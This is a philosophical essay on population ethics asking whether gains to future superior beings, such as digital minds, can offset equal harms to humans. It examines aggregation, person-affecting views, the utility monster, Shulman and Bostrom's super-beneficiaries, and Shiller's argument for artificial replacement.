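# Whether a benefit to future superior beings can make up for a harm to one's own kind

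## What does it mean to set a harm to us against a benefit to superior beings?

Moral philosophers who compare outcomes have to decide whose gains and losses count, and how much. They usually have in mind human beings, or human beings and the animals we know. But there may one day be superior beings, meaning beings that can live better lives than any human, have greater capacities, or both. They might be our enhanced descendants or conscious machines. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom 2020) builds its argument on the example of conscious machines.

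The equal-weight claim is that a benefit to superior beings fully makes up for a harm of the same size to one's own kind, meaning the group the person deciding belongs to, which here is humanity. Some moral views imply this claim, including the simplest form of utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, regardless of whose it is. Many people who find that ranking natural among humans resist it when the beneficiaries are not human, and it is not obvious whether they have noticed a morally relevant difference or are only favoring their own kind.

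The claim is modest in that it gives superior beings no extra weight. A unit of benefit to one of them counts as much as a unit of harm to a person.

### A case with numbers

Suppose one hundred people are alive, each with a life worth 100 units, where a unit measures how good a life is for whoever lives it. A policy would reduce the worth of each person's life by 10 units, a total loss of 1,000, and one superior being would gain 1,000. The gain could come about in two ways. In the improvement case, the being will exist with or without the policy, and the policy raises the worth of its life from 1,000 to 2,000. In the creation case, the being will exist, with a life worth 1,000, only if the policy goes ahead.

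| | The hundred people | The superior being | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement case, no policy | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Improvement case, policy | 9,000 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Creation case, no policy | 10,000 | does not exist | 10,000 |
| Creation case, policy | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |

According to the equal-weight claim, the policy makes the outcome neither better nor worse in either case. If the being stood to gain 1,001 units, the policy would make the outcome better by one unit, even though a hundred people would each lose a tenth of what their lives are worth.

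The last column depends on aggregation, which means adding up different individuals' gains and losses to reach an overall verdict. A town council aggregates when it closes a street because thousands of commuters will each save a few minutes, though a few shopkeepers will lose trade. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) states the utilitarian version, on which the best outcome is the one with the greatest net sum of benefits minus burdens. John Taurek rejected such sums in 1977, arguing that a lifeguard who can save either one swimmer or five should toss a coin, because the goods of separate people do not add up to a larger good that belongs to no one person.

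In the running case, a hundred people each stand to lose 10 units, while one superior being stands to gain 1,000. Someone who refuses to add these claims together, and instead compares individuals one pair at a time, will find that the being's claim is larger than each person's. Doubting aggregation is therefore not automatically a reason to side with the humans.

### Whose reason is it?

In *The Limits of Objectivity*, the text of his 1979 lectures, Thomas Nagel (2024) sorts reasons by their general form. A reason is agent-neutral if its form doesn't essentially refer to the person who has it. For example, anyone has a reason to do something that would reduce the amount of wretchedness in the world. A reason is agent-relative if its form does include such a reference, and self-interest is the clearest example. If something would be good for Jones and bad for Smith, Jones has reason to want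 it to happen, and Smith has the same reason to want it not to.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* has a homelier illustration. A woman phones a friend because the call will make the friend happy. Her reason might rest on either of these principles, in which *p* stands for the person acting and *A* for the act:

- If *A* will make someone happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.
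- If *A* will make *p*'s friend happy, then *p* has reason to promote *A*.

Under the principle about "someone", it is incidental that the person called is a friend, and calling a stranger would do as well if it produced as much happiness. The friendship is part of the reason to call under the principle about "*p*'s friend". This second principle is agent-relative, which means only that its condition refers to *p*.

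Parfit, who introduced the terms "agent-neutral" and "agent-relative", applies them to whole moral theories. An agent-neutral theory gives everyone common aims, such as reducing coercion, while an agent-relative theory gives different people different aims, such as each person's aim not to coerce others. These aims conflict when a person could reduce total coercion by coercing somebody, because doing so would serve the common aim but violate the personal one.

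If all reasons to promote well-being are agent-neutral, then a human official, any one of the hundred, and the superior being all have the same aim, and the tie in the table is a tie for each of them. If some of those reasons are agent-relative, the two outcomes might be equally good, and yet the humans would have reason to resist the policy and the being would have reason to press for it, without either side making a mistake.

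Favouring humanity over superior beings is a form of partiality, which means giving some individuals extra weight because of their relation to oneself. Parfit describes a mother, Clare, who can either give her child some benefit or give much greater benefits to an unfortunate stranger. She chooses her child because she loves him, which isn't selfish in the ordinary sense. Someone who favours humanity extends this kind of preference to a whole species, and it is an open question whether belonging to the same species can justify it.

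### Impartial, agent-neutral, impersonal

Impartiality describes the way someone chooses or judges, agent-neutrality describes the form of a reason, and impersonality describes a value. Writers on ethics often use the three words interchangeably.

Bernard Gert's definition of impartiality is useful because it is narrow. A person is impartial towards a group in a certain respect if her conduct in that respect does not depend on which members gain or lose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002) gives the example of a professor with five children who sits on a hiring committee. She can be impartial among her children in the care she gives them and among the candidates in judging their merits, while still caring more for her own children than for anyone else's. By the same definition, an official who does not mind which of the hundred people bears a loss is impartial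 among them, even if he prefers every one of them to the superior being.

A moral theory can be impartial without being agent-neutral. According to rule consequentialism, right acts are those that conform to the rules whose general adoption would do the most good. The theory is impartial in that it counts everyone's interests equally when choosing the rules. But it gives each person the aim of keeping the rules herself, and she may not break one to get other people to keep them more often. Since different people have different aims, the theory is agent-relative.

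An agent-neutral view can still be partial. A racist might hold that the well-being of one race matters more than that of others, and that this is an objective truth which everyone ought to accept. His view is agent-neutral because it gives people of every race the same aim, but it is also grossly partial. One way of defending a preference for humans has the same structure. On this defence, human well-being matters more, and a superior being ought to put it first too. On a different defence, each being has reason to favour its own kind. That reason is agent-relative, so a superior being has a matching reason to favour *its* kind over us. The two defences are easy to confuse, but they need very different support.

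The word "impersonal" causes the most confusion because it has two senses. Nagel imagines a man in hospital with severe burns who understands why his own pain gives him a reason to want a painkiller, but asks how the pain of the man groaning in the next bed could give him any reason to want that man to have one. Nagel thinks the question is crazy, because the neighbour's pain is just as awful and its awfulness is the reason. On his view, the pain is bad, not just bad for the person who has it. Its badness is impersonal in the sense that it doesn't depend on anyone's particular standpoint.

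Christine Korsgaard thinks we obscure an important distinction when we give in to the temptation to express this kind of contrast as one between what is good for someone and what is good absolutely. That wording also fits the hospital case badly, since relief for the man in the next bed is good absolutely *because* it is good for him.

In population ethics, which compares outcomes in which different individuals exist, calling value "impersonal" often also means that an outcome can have it without being better for anyone. Nagel describes a related category of "external" reasons, which do not depend on anyone's interests or desires. Plato and G. E. Moore believed that such reasons exist, Moore with beauty in mind, but Nagel is unsure. He adds that external reasons can be agent-relative, as with the rules against eating pork and breaking promises. So a reason can be independent of anyone's benefit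 and still not give everyone the same aim.

The improvement case needs only the hospital sense. The extra 1,000 units are good for a being that exists either way, and the open question is whether that gives anyone else a reason. In the creation case there is a second difficulty. Had the people kept their 10 units each, there would have been no superior being for whom that was worse. If it follows that creation does not benefit the being, then its 1,000 units can offset the loss only as value of the population-ethics kind. (They would still not be external value in Nagel's sense, since they consist in somebody's well-being.)

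### Superior in what way?

A being may be superior to humans in its life, its efficiency, its capacities or its moral status, and none of these guarantees another.

A better life is one that contains more of whatever makes lives good for those who live them. Efficiency is how much well-being a being gets from a given amount of resources, and Shulman and Bostrom call a being that is far more efficient than humans a super-beneficiary. A digital mind that needed very few resources to run might be highly efficient in this sense and live no better than an ordinary person. It need not be clever either. Shulman and Bostrom point out that, on theories that identify well-being with getting what one wants, satisfying a mind that wanted only that there be at least fourteen stars would take no resources. Higher capacities, such as deeper understanding or steadier moral judgment, are separate from both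 a better life and efficiency, since a being could surpass us in all of them and still be miserable.

Moral status is how much, and in what way, a being's interests count for its own sake. Kicking a dog causes pain that counts for the dog's sake, whoever owns it, whereas kicking a stone does the stone no wrong. If the same amount of pain counts for less in a dog than in a child, that is because the dog has lower status. Shelly Kagan holds that how much an interest counts depends on both its strength and the status of the being that has it. His view leaves room for beings with higher status than ours, which Shulman and Bostrom call super-patients.

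Going by the figures, the being in the running case is superior only in the first of these ways, because its life starts out worth ten times a human one. Efficiency plays no part, since the exchange is one for one. If a super-beneficiary took the being's place, the same sacrifice would yield more than 1,000 units. The figures also don't include status, so a reader who suspects that the being matters more or less than we do has to add that separately.

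### What the claim assumes

A defender of the equal-weight claim has to assume five things to conclude from the table that the people's loss is no objection to the policy.

1. Creating a being can benefit it, or can at least add value to the outcome. Only the creation case depends on this. On a person-affecting view, which holds that an outcome can be better or worse only if it is better or worse for someone, the being's 1,000 units may drop out of the sum and leave a plain loss.
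2. The superior being's interests count exactly as much as ours, unit for unit. If a unit of its well-being had half the weight of a unit of ours, the gain would come to 500 against 1,000; if it had twice the weight, the gain would come to 2,000.
3. The gains and losses of different kinds of being share a scale and can be summed. The table takes this for granted by using the same units in both columns. Someone still has to explain what makes a unit in a life that no human can imagine the same size as a unit in a human life.
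4. The resulting reasons are the same for everyone. Henry Sidgwick thought it self-evident that one individual's good matters no more than another's "from the point of view of the Universe", and also evident that a rational being must aim at the good generally. Nagel grants the equality and doubts that it settles what each of us has reason to do, given that each of us has a life of our own to lead.
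5. Imposing a harm weighs no more than withholding an equal benefit. Under the policy somebody takes 10 units from each of a hundred people. Without it the being merely goes without. Most people think it worse to take fifty pounds from a stranger's wallet than to keep fifty pounds that the stranger could have used.

If the first three assumptions hold, the outcomes are equally good. We need the other two to draw a conclusion from this about how to act. A person can accept that a single ranking of outcomes is valid for everyone and still deny, as many opponents of consequentialism do, that the ranking determines all our obligations.

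Someone may accept any one of the five assumptions and doubt the next, so we have to consider the objections to each separately. Not all of these objections favour humanity. A critic of the second assumption might argue that superior beings have higher status than we do, so the equal-weight claim gives them too little weight.

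## What is the case for counting the two equally?

The main argument for the equal-weight claim is about parts and wholes. Sidgwick (1907), in *The Methods of Ethics*, starts with a single life. We form the idea of a person's good on the whole by adding up the goods of different moments in her life, and we have no reason to care less about a moment just because it comes later. An hour of toothache next year is as bad as an hour today, if it is equally sure to happen. Sidgwick then applies the same reasoning to different individuals. We form the idea of universal good by adding up the goods of all humans and other sentient beings, and from the standpoint of that whole it makes no difference whose good a given part is.

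He does allow exceptions when someone has grounds for expecting more good in one case than in another, or is less certain of knowing or achieving another's good than her own. These exceptions depend on how much good there will be and how likely it is, not on what kind of being enjoys it.

### From individuals to kinds

Sidgwick agrees with Bentham and Mill that counting only human happiness, or leaving out any pleasure of any sentient being, would be "arbitrary and unreasonable". Animals' pleasures are hard to compare with ours, but he points out that everyone who gives animals any weight has the same difficulty. He also argues that when someone lives can't affect the value of her happiness, although our effects on later generations are less certain. Neither argument depends on a being's resembling us, so a defender of equal weight can extend them to superior beings without a new principle.

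Sidgwick sees nothing desirable in "the mere existence of human organisms, even if prolonged to eternity". He thinks we assume that our continued existence is good because we assume that the conscious life that comes with it is good on the whole. If he is right, a future without humans is worse only to the extent that it contains less conscious life that is good.

Sidgwick's argument still leaves room for differences between kinds. His principle of justice forbids A to treat B in a way that would be wrong if B did it to A, when the only ground is that they are different individuals. A difference in their natures can justify different treatment if someone can explain why it is a reasonable ground. Being human might be such a difference, but the burden of proof is on whoever claims that it is.

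A defender of humanity can also use a gap in Sidgwick's argument. Sidgwick admits that he can't refute an egoist who holds only that his own happiness is all-important *for him*. The argument applies only when the egoist adds that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, because it then has to be weighed against everyone else's. The same is true of a whole species. Those who hold that human well-being matters more have to explain why it is a larger part of universal good than the equal well-being of a superior being. They can avoid this by defending their preference as agent-relative, but they then have to deny Sidgwick's further claim that a rational being must aim at the good generally.

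Counting goods equally can lead to unequal shares. In a footnote, Sidgwick says that if the same resources would produce more happiness in B's hands than in A's, utilitarians must give them to B, however unequal the result. He prefers the more equal distribution only when two outcomes contain the same amount of happiness for the same number of individuals.

The improvement case from the running example is a tie of this sort, because there are 11,000 units and 101 individuals with or without the policy. The being already has ten times as many units as each person, and the policy would raise that to more than twenty-two times. Sidgwick's tie-breaker therefore favours the people, but not because they are human. It would also favour a hundred superior beings who stood to lose out to one human who was already better off. So the equal-weight claim, taken strictly, requires Sidgwick's sum without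 his tie-breaker. The tie-breaker gives the people little protection anyway, since it stops mattering as soon as the being stands to gain 1,001 units.

### The utility monster

In 1974 Robert Nozick challenged the view that we should decide what to do only by adding up benefits and harms. He imagined a utility monster, which gets far more out of any sacrifice than the rest of us lose by making it. If only the total matters, we should apparently give it everything we have, including our lives, and Nozick thought this plainly unacceptable. In *Constraints and Animals*, he also holds that at least some higher animals deserve some weight in our deliberations, so he was not defending the view that only humans count. He remarks that the claim about animals is difficult to prove, but that it is also difficult to prove that people count.

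The equal-weight claim leads to the utility monster only if we add that the being is a super-beneficiary. But a defender of the claim can't easily reject that result, because if an equal gain makes up for a loss, it would be strange if a much larger gain did not.

Parfit replies that we can't really imagine the case. Suppose billions of people live on starvation rations while the monster gets everything else. A small fraction of its resources would relieve their misery, so for this distribution to produce the greatest sum of well-being, the monster's life must be millions of times as much worth living as that of anyone we know. The gap between its life and ours at their best would have to be like the gap between ours and an oyster's, if oysters are conscious at all. Parfit suggests that in the presence of such a god-like being, we might begin to doubt our right to equality with it.

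In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit concedes that even a deeply impossible case can partly test a moral principle. Two years later, in *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, Parfit (1986) omits this concession and says that we can't test a principle by applying it to a case we cannot even imagine. The earlier position seems better. An oyster could not imagine a human life, but that is no evidence against human lives being far better than an oyster's. Our failure to imagine the monster is a reason to distrust our horror at it, but it doesn't show that such a being could not exist or that we would owe it nothing.

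Parfit then describes a utility monster that we can imagine by picturing one drab life and supposing that there are very many like it. It is an enormous population of people whose lives are barely worth living. They never suffer, but they have nothing except "muzak and potatoes". If there are enough of them, the total good in their lives exceeds that of ten billion people who all live extremely well. Parfit calls the claim that the drab population would be better the Repugnant Conclusion, and he thinks we should reject any principle that implies it. So the simple utilitarian view still faces an objection, and we can understand this one much better than the original utility monster.

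This second objection may not apply to superior beings. Most people are repelled by the idea that the size of the drab population could make up for the loss of nearly everything that makes a life good. A large population of superior beings would involve no such loss, since each of them could live better than anyone alive today. Parfit believes that the best theory would value both the quality and the quantity of lives, and a future full of superior beings might have more of both.

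Saying that we can't create such a future at the moment is no defence. Parfit considers a person who thinks that only the relief of suffering matters, and who must therefore agree that painlessly destroying all life would be best. If she finds that outcome terrible, she can't save her view by pointing out that nobody can bring it about, because her view still implies that she should regret our inability to do so. Likewise, a person who accepts equal weight and aggregation may have to regret that we can't yet make beings who would use our resources better than we do.

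### Routes to super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom argue that we may one day be able to make digital minds that are super-beneficiaries, and they describe nine ways this could happen. Having several routes matters because the possibility would be easy to dismiss if it depended on one disputed theory of well-being.

Two routes, rapid copying and low resource use, depend on hardly any theory. Software is quick to copy wherever there is hardware to run it, so digital minds could multiply in a fraction of a human lifetime. They could also need fewer resources than we do. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that sustains one human for a month sustains ten digital minds for a year, or 120 months of life instead of one. Anyone who thinks that these minds have moral status and that resource use matters has to take such figures seriously. Neither route makes any individual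 life better than ours, but the combined claims of so many ordinary lives could still be enormous.

A third route, speed, can make a single life very long. Computer hardware switches millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. They argue that if such a mind lived through a thousand years of experience in a calendar year, we should measure what it gains by the thousand years. This partly answers Parfit's worry about imagination, because we only need to picture one good year followed by many more, not an ecstasy beyond human reach. Faster hardware can also benefit a mind that already exists, so speed matters even to people who doubt that creating new beings does any good.

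The other routes lean more heavily on particular views:

- **Pleasure.** If well-being is pleasure, engineers could change the balance of a mind's experiences or extend their range. Human enjoyment fades through boredom and tolerance because evolution shaped it to promote reproduction rather than happiness. Evolution may also have made our worst pains more intense than our best pleasures, since a few moments in a fire can destroy all of an animal's chances of reproducing, whereas no single meal can do it a comparable amount of good. An engineered mind might enjoy pleasures as intense as the worst torments are painful.
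- **Preferences.** If well-being is getting what one wants, a mind could have exceptionally strong wants, as well as cheap ones like the wish for fourteen stars. The idea of exceptional strength runs into trouble. In the standard theory, the numbers that represent an agent's preferences record only how strong they are relative to one another, so multiplying them all by a million changes nothing. We need some further standard before we can say that one agent's desires are stronger than another's.
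- **Objective goods.** Some theories count knowledge, friendship, achievement or virtue as good for us in themselves. A digital mind might sustain more and deeper friendships than we can, or pursue projects with far more elaborate plans. On the Aristotelian view that a being flourishes by realizing its own nature, Shulman and Bostrom think that digital minds could at least equal us, but they are less sure what radically superhuman flourishing would be.

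The ninth route is the size of the mind. If well-being grows more slowly than resource use as minds get larger, vast numbers of tiny minds produce the greatest total, and if it grows faster, a few giant minds do. Human-sized minds would be the most efficient only if well-being grew faster than resource use up to about our size and more slowly beyond it. Shulman and Bostrom find this suspicious from an impartial standpoint, but less surprising if the concept of well-being is tied to human nature.

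"Sharing the World with Digital Minds" describes nine routes to super-beneficiaries and concludes that such beings are possible on most popular theories of well-being. The variety of routes supports this conclusion, because if any one theory is wrong, only some of the routes fail. It gives less support to the claim that digital minds would matter at all, because all nine routes assume that digital minds can have moral status.

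### One replacement at a time

A sequence of possible futures suggests that such beings are a problem even for people who don't judge outcomes by total well-being. In the first future, a hundred people use all the available resources, and each of their lives is worth 100 units. The resources needed for one person could instead support ten superior beings, each with a life worth 10,000 units. In the second future, ten of these beings exist in place of one person. In the third, twenty exist in place of two, and so on until there are a thousand superior beings and no humans. These are alternative futures, not successive stages of one history, so nobody dies to make room for anyone else.

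If each future is better than the one before it, and "better than" is transitive (if C is better than B and B is better than A, then C is better than A), then the last future is better than all the others, including the all-human future and every mixture.

The table gives the value of four of these futures on four views. The critical-level column uses a level of 50 units, and the prioritarian column uses square roots.

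| Future | Total | Average | Critical-level | Prioritarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 10,000 | 100 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| 99 people, 10 superior beings | 109,900 | about 1,008 | 104,450 | 1,990 |
| 50 people, 500 superior beings | 5,005,000 | 9,100 | 4,977,500 | 50,500 |
| 1,000 superior beings | 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 9,950,000 | 100,000 |

On the total view, each step is an improvement because it removes 100 units and adds 100,000. The average rises too, because it always lies between 100 and 10,000, and each step removes one life at 100 and adds ten at 10,000.

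On critical-level views, a life improves an outcome only by the amount by which it exceeds some threshold, and a life below the threshold makes the outcome worse. If the threshold is *c*, a human life contributes 100 − *c* and ten superior lives contribute 10 × (10,000 − *c*), which is larger whenever *c* is below 11,100. Once the threshold passes 100, each human life counts against the outcome, while superior lives still count in its favor until the threshold reaches 10,000. A threshold above 11,100 stops the sequence, but it implies that superior lives also make the outcome worse and that an empty world would be better than any of these futures.

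Prioritarianism, the view that a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, favors humans in the improvement case, because they are so much worse off than the superior beings. If we use square roots to give less weight to gains at higher levels, the value of the outcome falls from about 1,032 without the policy to about 993 with it. But prioritarianism still favors each replacement in the sequence, because replacing a human leaves no worse-off person in that human's place to be helped. A human life contributes the square root of 100, which is 10, and each superior life contributes the square root of 10,000, which is 100. Replacing one human with ten superior beings therefore raises the total by 990.

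The benefit would still outweigh the harm if the value of well-being were capped. Suppose well-being above the best human level, say 100 units, has no value. Each superior being then counts for no more than a very happy human, but ten of them replace each person.

A sceptic might count a superior being's well-being at only a hundredth of ours. The ten beings would still contribute 1,000 units against the person's 100. On the total view, only a weight below a thousandth would reverse the verdict. So denying the equal-weight claim isn't enough to protect a future for humans if superior beings are this efficient. To resist the sequence, one has to reject something else, perhaps by adopting a person-affecting view or by holding that additional well-being for a kind matters less the more that kind already has.

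### Shiller's argument for replacement

A ranking of futures doesn't tell anyone to bring the best one about. Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, took that further step in the journal *Bioethics* in 2017. His argument has four premises:

1. We will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way we choose, including consciousness, creativity and the capacity for love.
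2. It will be comparatively easy to make them without our defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that we can never satisfy.
3. We should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when the cost to us is comparatively low, even if this changes who those generations are. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. The same land, energy and materials would do more good if we used them to create and sustain artificial creatures instead of humans.

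He concludes that we should arrange for our extinction and devote our resources to artificial creatures once their lives would be significantly better than ours and would use resources more efficiently.

Shiller mostly takes the first two premises for granted, though he admits that the possibility of conscious machines is controversial. He supports that possibility by saying that engineers are getting better at reproducing the functions of neurons, and that if the right arrangement of artificial neurons acted just as we do, there would be considerable pressure to think it had experiences like ours. He bases the second premise on the idea that evolution selected our traits because they helped our ancestors survive, not because they made anyone happy.

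Shiller argues for the third premise from a principle that more people accept. According to his Future Nonmaleficence Principle, we should not improve our own well-being if doing so causes a far greater loss of well-being for future generations, even if our choice affects who they are. It would be wrong, for example, to go on warming the planet for economic gain on the grounds that the people who suffer will owe their existence to our decision. Shiller challenges anyone who accepts this principle to find a good reason for rejecting the third premise.

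One possible reason to count the two differently is the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. Shiller finds that distinction suspect and thinks its appeal comes from another, between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, which is irrelevant here because neither principle mentions intentions. Another possible reason is the distinction between lowering well-being and failing to raise it. This makes sense when the same person could be worse or better off. But if our choice determines who will exist, we can only choose between one group at a lower level and another group at a higher one. A rule against choosing the lower level then looks much like a rule in favour of choosing the higher. Shiller adds that measuring both from the course history is already on won't help if that course depends on what we choose.

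Shiller also argues that most policies that affect the far future will do both harm and good there. If harms gave us strong reasons and benefits gave us none, we might have to reject policies whose effects were good overall. This argument is not enough to support Shiller's view, because a person could let benefits to future generations offset harms to them without accepting that the benefits give us a reason to make sacrifices.

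The first argument is stronger, but the climate example may be persuasive for a narrower reason. Perhaps the polluters do wrong because they leave their successors with much worse lives than their own. Human children born in place of artificial ones need not be much worse off than the generation before them. So a person can condemn the polluters without agreeing that we must always choose the best available future.

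Shiller's principle is also weaker than the equal-weight claim in one respect. It applies only when the improvement is great and our sacrifice comparatively low, so it doesn't cover the running case, in which the people lose as much as the being gains. One can accept his principle and still give extra weight to human losses. His conclusion is alarming partly because it doesn't require treating a human loss and an equal gain to a superior being as a fair exchange.

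Shiller adds several limits. Nobody should force replacement on people who don't want it, and nobody has to die for it. Humanity could dwindle over several generations, and the last humans would have their artificial offspring for company. People may still have a right to produce human children if they choose. He doesn't insist that we have an obligation to replace ourselves, only that it would be the "good and decent" thing to do. But he also considers it about as plausible that we should replace all animal life on Earth, which would end suffering in the wild.

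The first of the three objections Shiller answers is that imperfection makes lives better. Overcoming an obstacle may be worth little if there was never any risk of failure. Shiller accepts this, but he thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have just the right amount of misery. Designers could give artificial creatures whatever limitations would be best for them, including mortality. This is a good reply to the idea that we need our particular flaws, but it depends on designers having a great deal of control over how other beings' lives will go.

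The second objection is that we could improve humans instead. Shiller thinks it would probably be easier to start from scratch than to repair bodies that did not evolve to be repaired. Even perfected humans would need food and space, so artificial creatures might make better use of the same resources.

According to the third objection, humans add to the diversity of the world, as gorillas and giant pandas do. Shiller replies that artificial creatures could differ from one another far more than humans do, and that humans have been very bad for natural diversity. He also doubts that it is fair to create beings with worse lives for the sake of variety. If the species has value of its own, he says, we could keep small communities of humans. But that would still end most of what people hope to hand on to their descendants, so it hardly meets the concern of someone who values humanity as more than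 a specimen.

Near the end, Shiller remarks that one may read the whole argument as a *reductio*, in which the unacceptable conclusion shows that at least one premise is false. He suggests three ways a sceptic could resist it. She may deny that we can create artificial minds, or that we could ever know we had done so. Shiller calls this reasonable but precarious, because it doesn't answer the moral question and a better understanding of the mind may refute it. She may say that something in us is irreplaceable, though he can't find a convincing candidate and considers an appeal to our naturalness *ad hoc*. Or she may say that we owe little to future generations, which he regards as an extreme view that few people hold.

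Shiller warns that our attachment to our own species resembles well-known biases in favour of our own sex or race, and asks readers to set it aside while they judge the argument. This request is fair if the attachment only distorts our judgment of how good each future would be, but it assumes too much if the attachment can itself be a reason. His list of ways to reject the argument also omits a less drastic version of the third. A person can hold that we owe a great deal to whoever will exist, and still deny that we benefit superior beings by making sure that they are the ones who exist.

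## Is it a benefit to superior beings to bring them into existence?

In the creation case, if the hundred people keep their 10 units each, no superior being exists to miss out on the 1,000. Many people think this settles the case, since the hundred would otherwise suffer a real loss for a gain that nobody would have missed.

Jan Narveson wrote in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, calls this the intuition of neutrality and argues that we rely on it all the time. When a government makes roads safer, the people it saves go on to have descendants, whose combined well-being is generally, and foreseeably, much greater than that of the people saved. Yet Broome knows of no economist who counts the descendants' well-being when valuing road safety. He doesn't think a shortage of resources explains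 this, because if new people's demands on resources outweighed the good in their lives, the same would be true on average of people who already exist, and we would be glad to lose them.

In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the procreation asymmetry, the view that we have a strong reason not to create someone whose life would not be worth living, but no reason to create someone just because her life would be worth living. Frick thinks that anyone who accepts this must explain why we have reason to do what is good for existing people but not for people we could create, and why the badness of a life counts against creating it but its goodness doesn't count in favour. The principle that harms generally matter more than benefits might explain why avoiding misery is more urgent than giving happiness, but it doesn't explain why benefiting people by creating them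 should matter so much less than benefiting people who already exist.

If the asymmetry holds, the being's 1,000 units give us no reason to adopt the policy in the creation case, so the people's loss is the only consideration left. The improvement case is unaffected. The asymmetry does not favour humans as such, since a hundred superior beings could appeal to it against a plan to create one more human at their expense.

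### Can existing be better than never existing?

One way to support neutrality is to deny that creating someone can benefit her. Narveson asked in 1967 whether a happy child is happier than he was before he was born, or happier than his alter ego, and concluded that neither question makes sense. Broome later gave a tighter argument. If living is better for a woman than never living, then never living would have been worse for her. But if she had never lived, there would have been no one for it to be worse for, so living cannot be better for her than never living.

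Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *The Value of Existence*, reject the second step of Broome's argument. "Better for" relates two states of affairs and a person, and it can hold only if all three exist. A state of affairs can exist as an abstract object even if it never comes about, but a person exists only if she lives. While a person is alive, it can be true that living is better for her than never living. Had she never lived, the relation could not have held, so nothing would have been better or worse for her. We normally assume that if one outcome is better for someone, the other would have been worse for her had it come about. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think we are used to this inference only because we usually compare outcomes in which the person exists.

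To explain how existing could be better or worse for someone than not existing, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz imagine a guardian angel who cares only about one person's interests. For her sake, the angel would prefer that she live a good life rather than not exist, and that she not exist rather than live a wretched one. The angel can have these preferences without assigning her any well-being in the outcome where she doesn't exist. They think even a level of zero would make no sense there, because only someone who exists can have a level of well-being. A sceptic may object that we understand what the angel would prefer "for her sake" only if we already understand what is better for her. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz admit that their analysis may be circular in this way, but they think it could still be informative.

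Parfit took the middle position that causing someone to exist can be good for her, but not better for her than the alternative. Frick accepts a version of this idea from Jeff McMahan, in which a life is good for the person who lives it, without comparison to anything else, if the good things in it outweigh the bad.

The size of the benefit also matters for the equal-weight claim. On the middle position, we can measure it by the good in the being's life, which is 1,000 units. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (Rabinowicz 2009) provisionally sets the zero of the scale at a life that is neither better nor worse for the being who lives it than not existing. If we do the same, the comparative position also gives 1,000 units. So in the creation case it makes little difference which of the two positions is right.

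Deciding whether existence can benefit someone also doesn't by itself settle whether we have a reason to create them. Broome denies that living can be better for someone than never living, but he doesn't accept the person-affecting view, so he can still say that a new life makes the outcome better. Frick grants that creating someone can be good for her but denies that this gives us a reason to create her.

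### The non-identity problem

Parfit's non-identity problem is a more serious difficulty for person-affecting views. Suppose we have to choose between conserving our resources and depleting them. If we deplete them, people alive now will be somewhat better off, but people a few centuries from now will have much worse lives than people would have had if we had conserved. The choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so eventually the two policies lead to entirely different populations. The people in the depleted world have lives worth living and would never have existed if we had conserved, so depletion is not worse for any of them. Yet almost everyone thinks we have a strong reason to conserve.

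In a smaller example from Frick, a woman has decided to have a child. She will have a moderately happy child if she conceives now, or a different, very happy child if she waits, and waiting has no downside for her. We think she has a strong reason to have the happier child, about as strong as a pregnant woman's reason to undergo a simple procedure that would make the child she is carrying very happy rather than moderately happy. But only the pregnant woman can make a choice that is worse for a particular child.

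Arrhenius and Rabinowicz make the problem starker by comparing two futures that are equally good for everyone alive now. In the first, all future people have excellent lives, and in the second, the same number of different people have hellish lives. If an outcome can be better only when it is better for someone, and existing can't be better or worse for anyone than not existing, then the first future is not better than the second.

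Some defenders of neutrality have tried to avoid such results by restricting whose well-being counts. Frick examines three of these restrictions:

- **Presentism** counts only people who exist now. It captures our lack of any reason to create happy people, but it also implies that a future person's misery is no reason against creating her.
- **Actualism** counts everyone who ever lives, given what we in fact do. Suppose we must create either one person who will spend 25 years in agony or another who will spend 50. Actualism implies that whichever we choose, we act wrongly and should have chosen the other, because the one we didn't create never becomes actual and her suffering doesn't count.
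- **Asymmetrical necessitarianism** counts happiness only if it goes to people who will exist whatever we do, but counts everyone's suffering. It gives the right verdict about miserable lives.

Some views count only the interests of people who exist now, others only those of people who exist at some time, and others only those of people who will exist whatever we choose. None of these views gives the woman in Frick's example a reason to have the happier of two possible children. That child does not exist yet, will never exist if she has the other one, and so does not exist whatever she chooses.

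Cases like these lead many philosophers towards impersonal reasons. On this view, the conserved future is better because the lives in it go better, even if it is better for nobody. If we accept this, we can't dismiss the being's 1,000 units just because nobody would have missed them. But we might still think it matters which lives there are without thinking it is good to add more.

### Strong and weak person-affecting views

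The person-affecting view has a strong and a weak form. On the strong form, one outcome can be better or worse than another only if it is better or worse for someone. On the weak form, whether an outcome is better or worse for someone is important, but other things also matter, such as the total or average level of well-being. A weak view can therefore rank conserving resources above depleting them, even if conserving them is no better for the people of the distant future.

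Weak views don't block the sequence in which ten superior beings repeatedly replace one human. They imply only that each replacement is no improvement in one respect, so the enormous increase in well-being may still make the outcome better overall. On a strong view, a replacement can't make the outcome better at all if it is better for no one.

If existing can be better for a superior being than not existing, then each replacement is better for someone. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think it can be, and they point out that the person-affecting restriction then permits any ranking of two outcomes if each contains people with good lives who are missing from the other. A replacement has that form, since the human is missing from one future and the ten beings are missing from the other. To stop the sequence, we therefore need both a strong person-affecting view and the claim that existing is never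 better for anyone than not existing.

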